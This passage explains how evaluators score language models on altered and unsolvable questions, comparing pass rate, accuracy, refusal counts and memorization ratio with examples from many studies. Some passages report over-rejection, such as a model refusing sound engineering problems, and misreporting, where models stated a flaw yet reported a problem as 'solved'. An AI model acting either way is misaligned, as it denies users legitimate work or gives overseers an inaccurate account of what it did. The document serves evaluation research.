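# Scoring language models on altered and unsolvable questions: pass rate, accuracy and refusal

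## Altered questions, unsolvable questions and the possible responses

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge bodies of text, and that text often contains the questions researchers later use to test them. A correct response can therefore come from recall, from reasoning or from some mixture of the two. To pull these apart, evaluators often change a known question so that the familiar answer is wrong, or so that the question has no answer at all, and then look at the response. How to score that response is less settled. Take a short arithmetic problem in three versions:

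- A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Maya buys 3 boxes and gives away 6 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?
- A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 6 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?
- A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Maya buys some boxes and gives away 6 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?

An altered question is one that has been edited so that its original answer is no longer correct. The original question here has 3 boxes, and its answer is 36 − 6 = 30. Changing the number of boxes to 4 changes the answer to 42.

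With "some boxes", Maya could have 6 pencils left, or 18, or 30, and we can't tell which from the wording. A question is unsolvable if it has no determinate answer as written. This one is unsolvable because a fact is missing, but a question can also be unsolvable because its conditions conflict, as they would if Maya's 3 full boxes held 40 pencils in all. In the "some boxes" version, 30 is still a possible answer, but a model that gives it has supplied a fact that isn't in the question.

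The answer key is the response the evaluator has fixed as correct, which is 30 for the first question, 42 for the second and "unsolvable" for the third. A solvable question and its unsolvable version form a twin pair when evaluators score them together.

Two scores are common. The pass rate is the share of altered questions on which the response is anything other than the original answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the response matches the answer key. Accuracy on altered questions cannot exceed the pass rate, because every correct new answer also differs from the original.

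### Why evaluators alter questions

If a model answers 30 to the version with 4 boxes, it has probably recited the answer to the version with 3. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested for this with 158 pairs of simple text problems. One original problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h (after about 2.3 hours). In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, and the expected answer is "They will never meet." DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025, scored 86 out of 100 on the original problems and 23 on the altered ones. The annotators were told to change both the solution method and the answer while changing as few words as possible. They could not just change the numbers, as in the box example, because models already cope well with new numbers.

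Riddles give more direct evidence about recall. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain it. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones. To measure memorization, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better the models had memorized a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may understate what they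 can do with it.

An edit is only useful if it changes the answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) added conditions to competition mathematics problems and required that the new conditions not contradict each other and that each altered problem have a solution different from the original. Of 650 variants made from one set of 130 problems, 50 passed these checks.

Many papers call altered questions "counterfactual". *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the word for mathematics questions with edited numbers, and *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024) uses it for tasks whose usual assumptions have been changed. *MatheMagic* (2025) even changes the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making the plus sign mean multiplication.

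The same word has an older use, for "what if" questions about causes. Suppose Maya missed her bus because she stopped to buy pencils. Would she have caught it if she hadn't stopped? The facts stay as they were, and the task is to work out what would have followed from a different event. An altered question states outright that Maya bought 4 boxes, so the model only has to read that fact and doesn't have to imagine a different event.

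### Four things that people call unanswerable

The word "unanswerable" covers at least four situations, and only a flawed question is unsolvable in the sense defined above.

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, paired 150 school-level problems with flawed versions and sorted the flaws into undefined variables, illogical scenarios (such as a hamster giving birth to kittens), incorrect assumptions, misused units and inconsistent conditions. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses two broader categories, questions that break a formal rule, such as division by zero, and questions whose answer exists but does not follow from the evidence supplied. The pencil problem with "some boxes" belongs to the second category because the boxes could be counted, but the problem does not give their number.

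Some questions have no known answer even though nothing is wrong with them. "How many planets in our galaxy carry life?" is clear and presumably has a true answer, but nobody knows it. A model that replies "nobody knows" is right, though it has not found a flaw in the question. Benchmarks, or standard test sets, often mix unanswered questions with flawed ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions with unknown answers alongside underspecified questions, false premises, matters of opinion and outdated information. This mix is reasonable for a study of when models should hold back, but less helpful to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model detects a missing number.

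Some questions have an answer that a particular model cannot reach. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to say whether a question lacked a unique answer ("data uncertain") or was merely too hard for them ("model uncertain"). Many models could not tell the two apart. On reasoning tasks, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, an open model, was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%). But it scored 0.0 against 84.8 on recognizing its own limits, a measure that combines how many such cases a model caught with how often it was right to claim one. Ren and colleagues suspect that models trained hard on reasoning come to expect a solution, and so treat a failure to find one as a fault in the question. If so, a model that calls a question unsolvable will sometimes only have failed to solve it.

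Finally, a model may refuse a request on policy grounds even when the request is well worded and the model has the information, as with instructions for making a poison. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on abstention, treats human values as a separate ground for not answering, alongside the state of the query and the limits of the model's knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise separates refusals due to missing knowledge from refusals for safety. Policy refusals should be rare in a test about pencils and boxes but could occur in one about medicine or chemistry, where a scorer who counts all refusals together can't distinguish them from other kinds.

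### Six responses and how the scores treat them

A model given an altered version of the pencil problem can give the original answer, 30. For the version with 4 boxes, the only one that has a correct new answer, it can give that answer, 42. It can also give some other definite answer, such as 48 for the version with 4 boxes if it doesn't subtract the pencils that Maya gave away.

In some tests, wrong answers that match neither the altered version nor the original are common. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote Wikipedia passages with invented names, dates and figures and asked nine models the same questions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, only 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's wrong answers matched the answer for the real passage.

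The model can also decline to give a number. A diagnosis identifies why the question has no answer as written, such as "The problem does not say how many boxes she bought." A bare refusal, such as "I don't know", identifies no flaw. In a study of engineering problems by Yang and Wang (2026), *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, the open model gpt-oss-120b gave bare refusals to 10 of 30 flawed problems and 14 of the 30 sound ones, each time citing only the difficulty of doing the computation by hand. Rejecting a sound problem is called over-rejection, whether or not the response identifies a supposed flaw.

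The last possibility is no usable output: a blank, a response that breaks off before any answer, or text that the grader cannot interpret.

| Response | Pass rate, solvable altered question (4 boxes) | Accuracy, solvable altered question | Pass rate, unsolvable question (some boxes) | Accuracy, unsolvable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | Fail | Wrong | Fail | Wrong |
| Correct new answer | Pass | Right | None exists | None exists |
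| Another definite answer | Pass | Wrong | Pass | Wrong |
| Diagnosis | Pass | Wrong (over-rejection) | Pass | Right |
| Bare refusal | Pass | Wrong (over-rejection) | Pass | Depends on the grading rule |
| No usable output | Pass, unless dropped | Wrong, unless dropped | Pass, unless dropped | Wrong, unless dropped |

The pass rate only distinguishes the original answer from all other responses, so its two columns are nearly the same. On some tasks, such as reading a document with a planted falsehood, a response that passes can be the wrong one. Accuracy needs a reliable key because it counts a diagnosis as correct only when the question has no answer.

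Graders disagree about whether a bare refusal is a correct response to an unsolvable question. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark written by mathematicians, includes 99 ill-posed problems and gives credit on them only to a response that diagnoses the flaw. Yang and Wang count a "cannot solve" status or a withheld answer as a rejection, whether or not the model names the defect, so their rule would accept an "I don't know" that *Soohak* would mark wrong.

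Refusals can be numerous enough that how they are counted changes the result. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) gave models passages containing a planted answer and separately counted the responses that followed the passage, resisted it or refused. A Llama model followed the passage on 46% of 5,889 items and refused on 618. Adding the refusals to the responses that followed the passage would raise the figure to 56%. A Gemma model never refused, so this choice would not affect its figure.

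Unusable output raises a similar but smaller problem, because the definition of the pass rate, read literally, counts a blank response as a pass. Fascendini and colleagues dropped the 87 of 5,400 trials that had no response or had reasoning too ambiguous to classify, which is too few to move their averages much. Dropping such trials would matter more if a model often ran out of time.

Some responses fit more than one row. A model might write, "The number of boxes is missing; assuming 3, she has 30 left." This reply contains both a diagnosis and the original answer. Yang and Wang found this pattern in three recent Anthropic models. The models failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies, and in 11 of those 12 they stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies questions that an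 image cannot settle, gives each response one main label and adds a separate flag when it contains both a refusal and an attempt. Without a flag or something similar, the grader has to choose one row, and the score partly depends on that choice.

### Other scores with similar names

"Pass rate" is not a standard name for the share of departures from the original answer, and a writer who uses it should define it. Some papers report the opposite quantity, the share of responses that match the original. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) uses a "memorization ratio", the number of original answers divided by the number of original and correct new answers together:

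$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ is the share of answers that match the substituted fact. The memorization ratio excludes all other answers. If a model gives the original answer to 30 of 100 altered questions, the correct new answer to 50 and some other answer to 20, its pass rate is 70% and its accuracy is 50%, but its memorization ratio is 37.5%, which is not the complement of either.

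Elsewhere "pass" nearly always means success. In programming, a pass rate is the share of test cases that a piece of code handles correctly, and *X-Coder* (2026) uses it that way. The related measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) gives the usual estimate for a question with n attempts, of which c succeed:

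$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 2 successes in 8 attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 79%. The gap can also be large on flawed questions. In *Soohak*, the open model GLM-5 diagnosed the ill-posed problems in 49% of attempts on average, but diagnosed 74% of them at least once in three attempts. A wrong number gets no credit in either figure, so neither is a pass rate in the sense used for altered questions.

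### Three views on scoring

Evaluators who alter questions take one of three broad approaches to scoring. The pass-rate approach counts any departure from the original answer as a success, because the test is meant to catch recitation. The accuracy approach counts only responses that match the answer key, which is "unsolvable" for questions that have no answer. The separate-outcome approach reports refusals separately. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), for example, lists correct answers, rejections and the sum of the two.

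## The case for counting any departure from the original answer

If a model still answers 30 when Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils instead of 3, it is most likely repeating the answer to the original problem, which it probably saw in training. The test was built to detect this kind of recitation, and it does so whatever the correct answer to the altered problem is.

Counting any departure from the original answer saves the evaluator work. To mark a response as a repeat, she needs only the original answer, which came with the question, and a reason to believe that the edit made it wrong. That reason can be much easier to find than a new solution. If an edit raises the number of boxes to 4, the number of pencils must rise too, so the original answer of 30 must be wrong even if nobody works out that the new answer is 42. The saving is larger on competition mathematics, where a new solution takes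 expertise and may itself contain a mistake. The same rule covers questions that an edit has left without any answer, and nobody has to decide first whether "unsolvable" is the correct response.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of recitation. A model that answers 48 or 41 to the 4-box question has only made an arithmetic mistake, but it loses the same point as a model that recited the original answer. If accuracy falls after an edit, the model may have been reciting, or the edited questions may be harder. Counting how often a model gives the original answer separates recitation from most other mistakes.

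### From the memorization ratio to later measures

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* quantified this idea in 2021. The researchers took reading questions whose answers are names, dates or figures and replaced the answer throughout the accompanying passage. For example, one question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and they changed its passage so that the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the real passage, and sorted its new answers into original (Germany), substitute (Taiwan) and other. The memorization ratio uses only the first two groups.

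A model trained on search-engine questions returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75%. Both also gave many answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute. The proportion of original answers rose with model size in a family ranging from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

The ratio requires the substitute answer as well as the original, so it does not avoid the drawbacks of a new key. The same paper gives some idea of these drawbacks. Human graders highlighted the words in a passage that answered the question, and their choice matched the key for 91% of the unaltered examples and 82% of those with a substitute drawn from the same dataset. Later tests often count only matches with the original answer.

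Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, did this with questions about long documents. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question to contradict the original, but left the document unchanged. Some of the rewritten questions had no answer, so the models could reply "I don't know". On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions, GPT-4o to 18% and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%. In this report's terms, the models' pass rates were 60%, 82% and 87%. Calculating these rates did not require writing new answers.

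Those repeats may not all have come from memory, because the document still contained the material that supported the original answer. A model that missed the change in the question could have taken the old answer from the document. Fang and colleagues also asked the original questions without the document, which gives a rough check. Qwen2.5-32B answered 27% of the HotpotQA questions correctly that way but repeated the original answer to 37% of the rewritten ones, so some of its repeats probably came from reading the document. GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly without the document (41%) and was among the models that repeated the original answers least.

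In *MatheMagic*, which changes the rules of arithmetic, the corresponding measure is the share of answers that would be right under the ordinary rules. About 20% of the altered problems keep their ordinary answer by coincidence. One rule rotates the digits of each number, for example, and rotating 52 by two places gives 52 again. A model that had mastered every new rule would still match ordinary arithmetic about a fifth of the time, so an evaluator who wants a pass rate has to remove those problems first. In another condition, the prompt warns that notation has changed but gives neither the rule nor any examples, so the ordinary answer is a sensible guess and repeating it is hardly a fault.

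The number-edit test in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* comes closest to the pencil example. It uses 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each model and language, the researchers kept the problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts without written reasoning, because it might have memorized them. They then changed one number in each. The largest model matched the original answer on 32% of the edited English problems without written reasoning and on 20% with it. In Japanese the figures were 47% and 26%.

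These percentages overstate recitation. According to a check with another model, around 10% of the edits left the answer unchanged, so up to about ten points of each figure could be correct answers, which is why the researchers call their figures an upper bound on memorization. The scores also cover ten attempts per problem, and a problem apparently counts if any one attempt gives the original answer. The fall from 32% to 20% is easier to trust than either number alone, since both come from the same edited problems.

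### What separates the pass rate from accuracy

Take a set of solvable altered questions and let *o* be the share of responses that give the original answer, *c* the share that give the correct new answer, *w* the share that give some other definite answer, *r* the share that refuse, with or without a diagnosis, and *u* the share with no usable output. Every response falls into one of these groups, so the shares add up to 1. The pass rate *P* and accuracy *A* are then

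$$P = 1 - o = c + w + r + u, \qquad A = c$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$P - A = w + r + u$$

The gap is the share of other wrong answers, refusals and unusable outputs. For unsolvable questions, the equation still holds if *c* stands for the responses that count as correct under the answer key and *r* for the refusals that don't. If the evaluator excludes unusable outputs, both scores are divided by 1 − *u* and the gap becomes (*w* + *r*)/(1 − *u*).

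The memorization ratio follows from the same two scores, as long as there is a correct new answer:

$$M_R = \frac{o}{o + c} = \frac{1 - P}{(1 - P) + A}$$

If every response is either the original answer or the correct new one, the pass rate and accuracy both equal 1 − *M_R*, so it doesn't matter which of the three an evaluator reports. The choice matters more as other responses become more common.

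*MatheMagic* sorted Qwen2.5-72B's answers into correct answers, reversions to ordinary arithmetic, novel errors and unreadable output. As the researchers gave the model more examples of a new rule, reversions became rarer on most tasks, but novel errors became more common because the model had begun to misapply the rule instead of ignoring it. The pass rate counts both the correct answers and the novel errors as progress.

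With no examples, 64% of the output from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the same family, was unreadable. If the evaluator kept those responses, they alone would give the model a pass rate of at least 64%, even though its accuracy was 3.9%. With 32 examples, the unreadable share fell to 22.4%, and the model gave the ordinary answer more often than with any other number of examples. Its pass rate would have fallen because it had learned to put its answer in the required format.

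### Yes/no questions and guessing

Pass rate and accuracy are equal on yes/no questions if the edit reverses the answer and the model always answers yes or no, because the only way to avoid the old answer is to give the new one. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five models questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about altered images, including pictures of animals with an extra leg. The models were right 25.1% of the time, so their pass rate was also 25.1% if they always answered yes or no.

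However, yes-or-no questions are a poor way to detect recitation. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left them out of a similar test because models that read images tend to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows. A "yes" to the question about four legs may come from that tendency or from knowledge of animals. A model that always answered "no" would score 100% without using the picture.

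With more options, a guesser does better on the pass rate and worse on accuracy. If a question has *k* options, one of them the original answer and one the correct new answer, random guessing gives

$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{k}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{k}$$

| Options | Pass rate from guessing | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

A guesser passes nearly every time on an open question such as the pencil problem, where any number is possible. A program that always answers "7" would have a 100% pass rate on any test in which 7 is never the original answer.

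The same arithmetic helps the pass-rate view in one respect. The more possible answers there are, the less likely a model is to land on the original by accident, and the stronger the evidence when it does. Suppose that a model recites on a share ρ of the questions, and on the others gives the original answer by accident with probability ε. Then

$$o = \rho + (1 - \rho)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \rho = \frac{o - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

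On open-ended questions ε is usually close to zero, so the share of original answers is a fair estimate of how often the model recites. On four-option questions, a model that guesses whenever it isn't reciting will still give the original answer on a quarter of the questions it guesses (ε = 0.25). If such a model gives the original answer 40% of the time overall, it recites on only 20% of the questions. Evaluators who use multiple-choice questions should therefore report the guessing rate with the result.

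Accidents need not be random, though. A model that miscounts a dog's five legs is more likely to say four than nine, and four is the usual number. Small edits to small numbers make this kind of accident more likely.

### Two models ranked both ways

The two scores can put models in opposite orders. Suppose that two models, X and Y, each answer 100 solvable altered questions:

| | Model X | Model Y |
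|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 20 | 5 |
| Correct new answer | 70 | 40 |
| Another wrong answer | 8 | 35 |
| Refusal | 2 | 20 |
| **Pass rate** | 80% | 95% |
| **Accuracy** | 70% | 40% |
| **Memorization ratio** | 22% | 11% |

Y's pass rate is 15 points higher than X's, but its accuracy is 30 points lower. This is because 55 of Y's 95 passes are not correct answers, compared with 10 of X's 80.

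Y also has the better memorization ratio, even though that ratio excludes the wrong answers and refusals that raise Y's pass rate. Y recites the original answer less often than X, both in total and relative to its correct answers. Someone checking whether a test has leaked into the training data would have more reason to worry about X, although X is still the better choice for counting pencils.

A defender of the pass rate can accept all this. Y's 95% correctly measures how often it avoided the original answer. But a reader who sees "95%" under the heading of reasoning may mistake Y for the better reasoner, especially when the score is called a "pass" rate.

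### Altered pictures

Several tests with altered pictures report separate figures for the original answer, the correct answer and all other answers. The original answer in these tests is whatever is normally true of the subject, such as four legs for a dog.

Vo and colleagues made small changes to well-known images. They added a leg to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars or stripes on flags, took pieces off chessboards, and added or removed rows on game boards. They also included optical illusions, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours. The five models, all from the first half of 2025, had answered every question correctly on a set of 66 unaltered images. In the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar answer.

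The accuracy average includes unaltered illusions, for which the familiar answer is correct, so the two figures are not shares of the same set of answers. Subtracting therefore doesn't show that about 7% of the answers were wrong in some other way. The grids don't have this problem, because every grid contains an odd cell. The models counted that cell correctly 22.4% of the time, gave the number that fitted the surrounding pattern 43.5% of the time, and gave other responses the remaining 34.1% of the time. Their pass rate on the grids was therefore 56.5%, more than twice their accuracy.

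The grids also cast doubt on the idea that models repeat an answer because they recall it. The researchers had invented the patterns, so the models could not have memorized them. The expected number came from the rest of the picture.

When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, familiar answers fell by 40.6 points but accuracy rose by only 21.1. The order of the models changed too. OpenAI's o4-mini now gave the familiar answer least often (28.5%) but also had the lowest accuracy (32.5%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy (42.5%) although it gave the familiar answer 39.7% of the time. The mixture of altered and unaltered illusions makes the exact figures hard to compare, but this is roughly the pattern of X and Y. In models that reasoned without tools, the pass rate kept improving as the reasoning grew longer, because familiar answers kept falling, but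 counting accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) built PriVE-Bench, a benchmark of 1,469 altered images of objects, clothing, countable parts and brain scans. A grader labels each response as correct, biased (it follows the familiar expectation) or other, and the researchers report all three outcomes. "Other" includes vague and unreadable responses, but they left out empty responses and technical failures. Their prompts reminded the models of the familiar expectation before asking about the picture, so the test is harsher than ordinary use.

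*CounterCount* uses four-option questions about 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has a normal picture and an altered one in which the subject has an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. People answered correctly for 97.5% of the altered pictures. With extended reasoning switched off, sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 from mid-2026, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the familiar count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11.4%.

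| Test | Model | Familiar answer | Other response | Pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 51.3% | 2.0% | 48.7% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 53.9% | 6.4% | 46.1% | 39.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.8% | 0.9% | 41.2% | 40.3% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Mean of 16 | 39.1% | 11.4% | 60.9% | 49.5% |
| Vo and colleagues, grids only | Mean of 5 | 43.5% | 34.1% | 56.5% | 22.4% |

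Gemma-3-12B beats Qwen3-VL-32B by 4.9 points on pass rate but trails it by 0.6 points on accuracy, a difference too small to rank the two models. A reader who saw only the pass rates would think Gemma was clearly better at looking at the picture, but the accuracy scores don't support that.

A change to the input can mislead in the same way. Sun and colleagues gave the models a close-up of the relevant part of the image. For InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, this cut familiar answers by 2.8 points and accuracy by 5.7 points, while other responses rose by 8.5 points. The close-up therefore raised the pass rate but lowered accuracy. The researchers track other responses because a model can stop following expectations by becoming unsure, without seeing the image any better.

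In *CounterCount*, the methods that improved the pass rate mostly improved accuracy too. When the researchers warned the models that some images had been altered, familiar answers fell by 4.8 points and accuracy rose by 4.3, so nearly all of the improvement in the pass rate came from correct answers. With reasoning switched on in four of the models, familiar answers fell by 3.2 points and accuracy rose by 3.8.

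Random guessing would avoid the familiar count 75% of the time. The sixteen models avoided it only 60.9% of the time on average, 14 points less, though they were right about twice as often as a guesser. A pass rate below chance is good evidence that something biases the models towards the familiar answer. If the models guessed at random whenever they weren't following expectations, the formula above would put the share of pictures where they followed expectations at about 19%. If they never gave the familiar count by accident, the share would be 39%. The true share is probably between the two.

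### When refusals seem to change the order

Refusals also add to the gap, and a model that refuses often can gain a lot from them. The false passages in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* seem to offer an example. One claims that the BBC develops macOS. The original answer is Apple, so the pass-rate rule counts any other response, including a refusal, as a departure.

Llama followed the passage less often than Mistral (45.8% of the items against 53.6%), but it refused 618 times and Mistral only 7. If refusals also count as departures, Llama rises to 56.3% and Mistral to 53.7%, which appears to put Llama ahead.

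That conclusion holds only if every response the paper lists under "resists" is the original answer, and the paper does not define the category that narrowly. The counts for following, resisting and refusing add up to the total number of items for each model, so an answer such as "Microsoft", which is neither the planted answer nor the true one, was probably counted under "resists". Such answers would count as departures too, so 56.3% and 53.7% are minimum pass rates, and the true figures could be higher by different amounts. The 2.6-point gap between the models is also too small to rely on, because two rounds of scoring under the same rules differed by up to 2.9 points for Mistral. The table shows that Llama refused far more often than Mistral, but not which model gave the original answer less often.

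### Using the rate as a measure of recall

Defenders of the pass rate have a good reply to most of these cases, which is that it should be used only to measure recall and calculated only on questions the model first answered correctly in their original form. Whether a refusal deserves credit and whether the new answer was right are then separate questions.

The second condition matters because a model cannot recite an answer it never learned. Suppose a weak model answers 40 of 100 original questions correctly and repeats 10 of those answers after the edit. A strong model answers 90 correctly and repeats 18. On all 100 questions, the weak model has the better pass rate, 90% to 82%. On the questions each model originally answered correctly, the strong model has the better pass rate, 80% to 75%.

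Something like this may be happening with Gemma-3-12B, whose lead on the pass rate could come partly from knowing less. Sun and colleagues found that it was right on only 60.9% of the unaltered pictures, against 83.7% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A model that doesn't associate a brand with its usual logo has no familiar answer to give when the logo is altered.

Restricting the questions changes real figures as well. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, the share of Llama's answers that followed the false passage was 46% on all items and 41% on those where it had already given a definite answer that differed from the planted one. For Mistral the figures were 54% and 53%. This filter is looser than requiring a correct answer, but it serves the same purpose of ensuring that the model has a belief for the passage to override.

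This restriction gives each model its own set of questions, and a strong model's set will include harder ones. An evaluator who wants to compare models should also report the rate on the questions that all of them first answered correctly, if enough remain. A single correct answer may also be luck, especially on a multiple-choice question, and the number-edit test included a problem if one attempt in ten succeeded. Requiring several correct attempts would give better evidence that the model knew the answer.

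Even then, repeating the original answer shows recall only if other explanations are unlikely. The edit must have changed the correct answer, the accompanying text should not contain the old answer, and a careless reader should be unlikely to reach the old answer by accident. The 4-box pencil question does well on all three conditions. The five-legged dog does less well on the third, and the rewritten questions in *LastingBench* do badly on the second.

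Counting any departure from the original answer is easiest to defend when the model gets no credit for departing. Fang and colleagues used repeats of the original answer to find questions that might have leaked into training data. They marked a question as suspect if DeepSeek-R1 gave the original answer to its contradictory version, answered it without the document or failed on a reworded version, and they then rewrote the supporting text. These checks led them to revise 71% of the HotpotQA questions. If the model gave some other answer to the contradictory version, they did not flag the question on that check, and they did not have to treat the answer as evidence of good reasoning.

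## The case for accuracy with "unsolvable" in the answer key

When the question says Maya bought "some boxes", the answer "The problem does not say how many boxes Maya bought" is as correct as 42 is when the question says she bought 4. A careful reader can reach that answer without special knowledge, and anyone can check it against the wording. Advocates of accuracy therefore want evaluators to write "unsolvable" in the answer key and grade the question like any other.

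Their main objection to the pass rate is that it rewards invented numbers. A model that replies "18" passes without pointing out that the number of boxes is missing. It has made up that number, just as it would have by answering "30", and a person who relies on the answer is no better off. The pass rate is therefore acceptable to an evaluator who only wants to detect recitation, but not to one who wants to know whether the model will point out a missing number.

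### Reading comprehension: credit for a blank

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, built this rule into SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. In the original SQuAD, the accompanying paragraph always contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking the most likely phrase. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called, and a hasty reader will say "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

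A system scores 1 on an unsolvable question if it abstains and 0 otherwise. The systems of the time estimated the probability that a question had no answer and returned a blank when the estimate passed a threshold. The best one scored 66.3 on a measure of word overlap with the answer key, while people scored 89.5. The same design had scored 85.8 on the original test.

For both people and systems, about half of the wrong answers to the unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting phrase that the question's writer had marked. Some of the rest may have been close variants of it, but a rule that failed only the tempting phrase would have counted about half of the errors as correct. The pass rate is a similar rule, since it fails only the original answer.

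The SQuAD key also has weaknesses. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the "unanswerable" questions and found that 7 were answerable. A blank also gives no reason, so a system that detected that the treaty had no name gets the same point as one that returned nothing because the paragraph was difficult. That mattered less in 2018, when these systems could only copy a phrase or return nothing, but a chatbot can give a reason.

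### Multiple choice: "None of the other answers"

Suppose the original pencil question, with 3 boxes, had the options 18, 30, 42 and 48. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) would replace 30 with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice. The question is still solvable, but the model again has to reject all the numbers listed. The pass rate would be useless here because the memorized answer is no longer an option, so every available choice departs from it.

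The method needs no new solutions and works in any subject. The researchers applied it to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and to 950 from a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions, each in English and Spanish. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and 50% on the private set. To allow for guessing, they also reported Cohen's kappa, which for accuracy *A* on questions with *M* options is

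$$\kappa = \frac{A - 1/M}{1 - 1/M}$$

Random guessing gives a kappa of zero. The last column below applies the formula to the accuracy figures for English MMLU, which has four options per question.

| Model | Accuracy, original options | Accuracy, "None of the other answers" correct | Kappa after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 0.44 |
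| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | −0.21 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did far worse than random guessing, which a lack of knowledge can't explain. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from real exams that "none of the others" is seldom right. If so, a low score reflects a bias against that option as well as reliance on memory, and the test can't separate the two.

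Models can also be biased towards "none of the above". In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), it was correct for 25% of the questions, but reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and other models 30%. In their written working, the reasoning models often treated the question as a trick. Sánchez Salido and colleagues made the option correct in every altered question, so this habit would raise a model's score. DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, the two reasoning models in their sample, had the smallest drops on English MMLU. The journal version of the study, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), also reports smaller drops for recent models trained to reason. Part of that advantage could come from suspicion of the question format. An evaluator can check this by adding questions on which "none of the others" is wrong.

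Scores also depend on the wrong options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists with every correct choice removed. When the researchers filled the lists with random choices from elsewhere in the dataset, the models picked "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. When the researchers kept the plausible wrong choices from a set of European human-rights cases, the models picked it 7% to 37% of the time. A high score on this format may therefore only mean that the other options were easy to dismiss.

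### Open mathematics: a stated diagnosis

Open-ended questions have no options to choose from, so someone has to read the response and decide whether it says the problem has no answer. In RoR-Bench, a benchmark Yan and colleagues built to test for recitation, 32 of the 158 altered text problems and 2 of the 57 altered picture problems have no solution. One of these asks how to find the odd ball with a balance that doesn't weigh accurately, and another asks which way the smoke blows from an electric locomotive.

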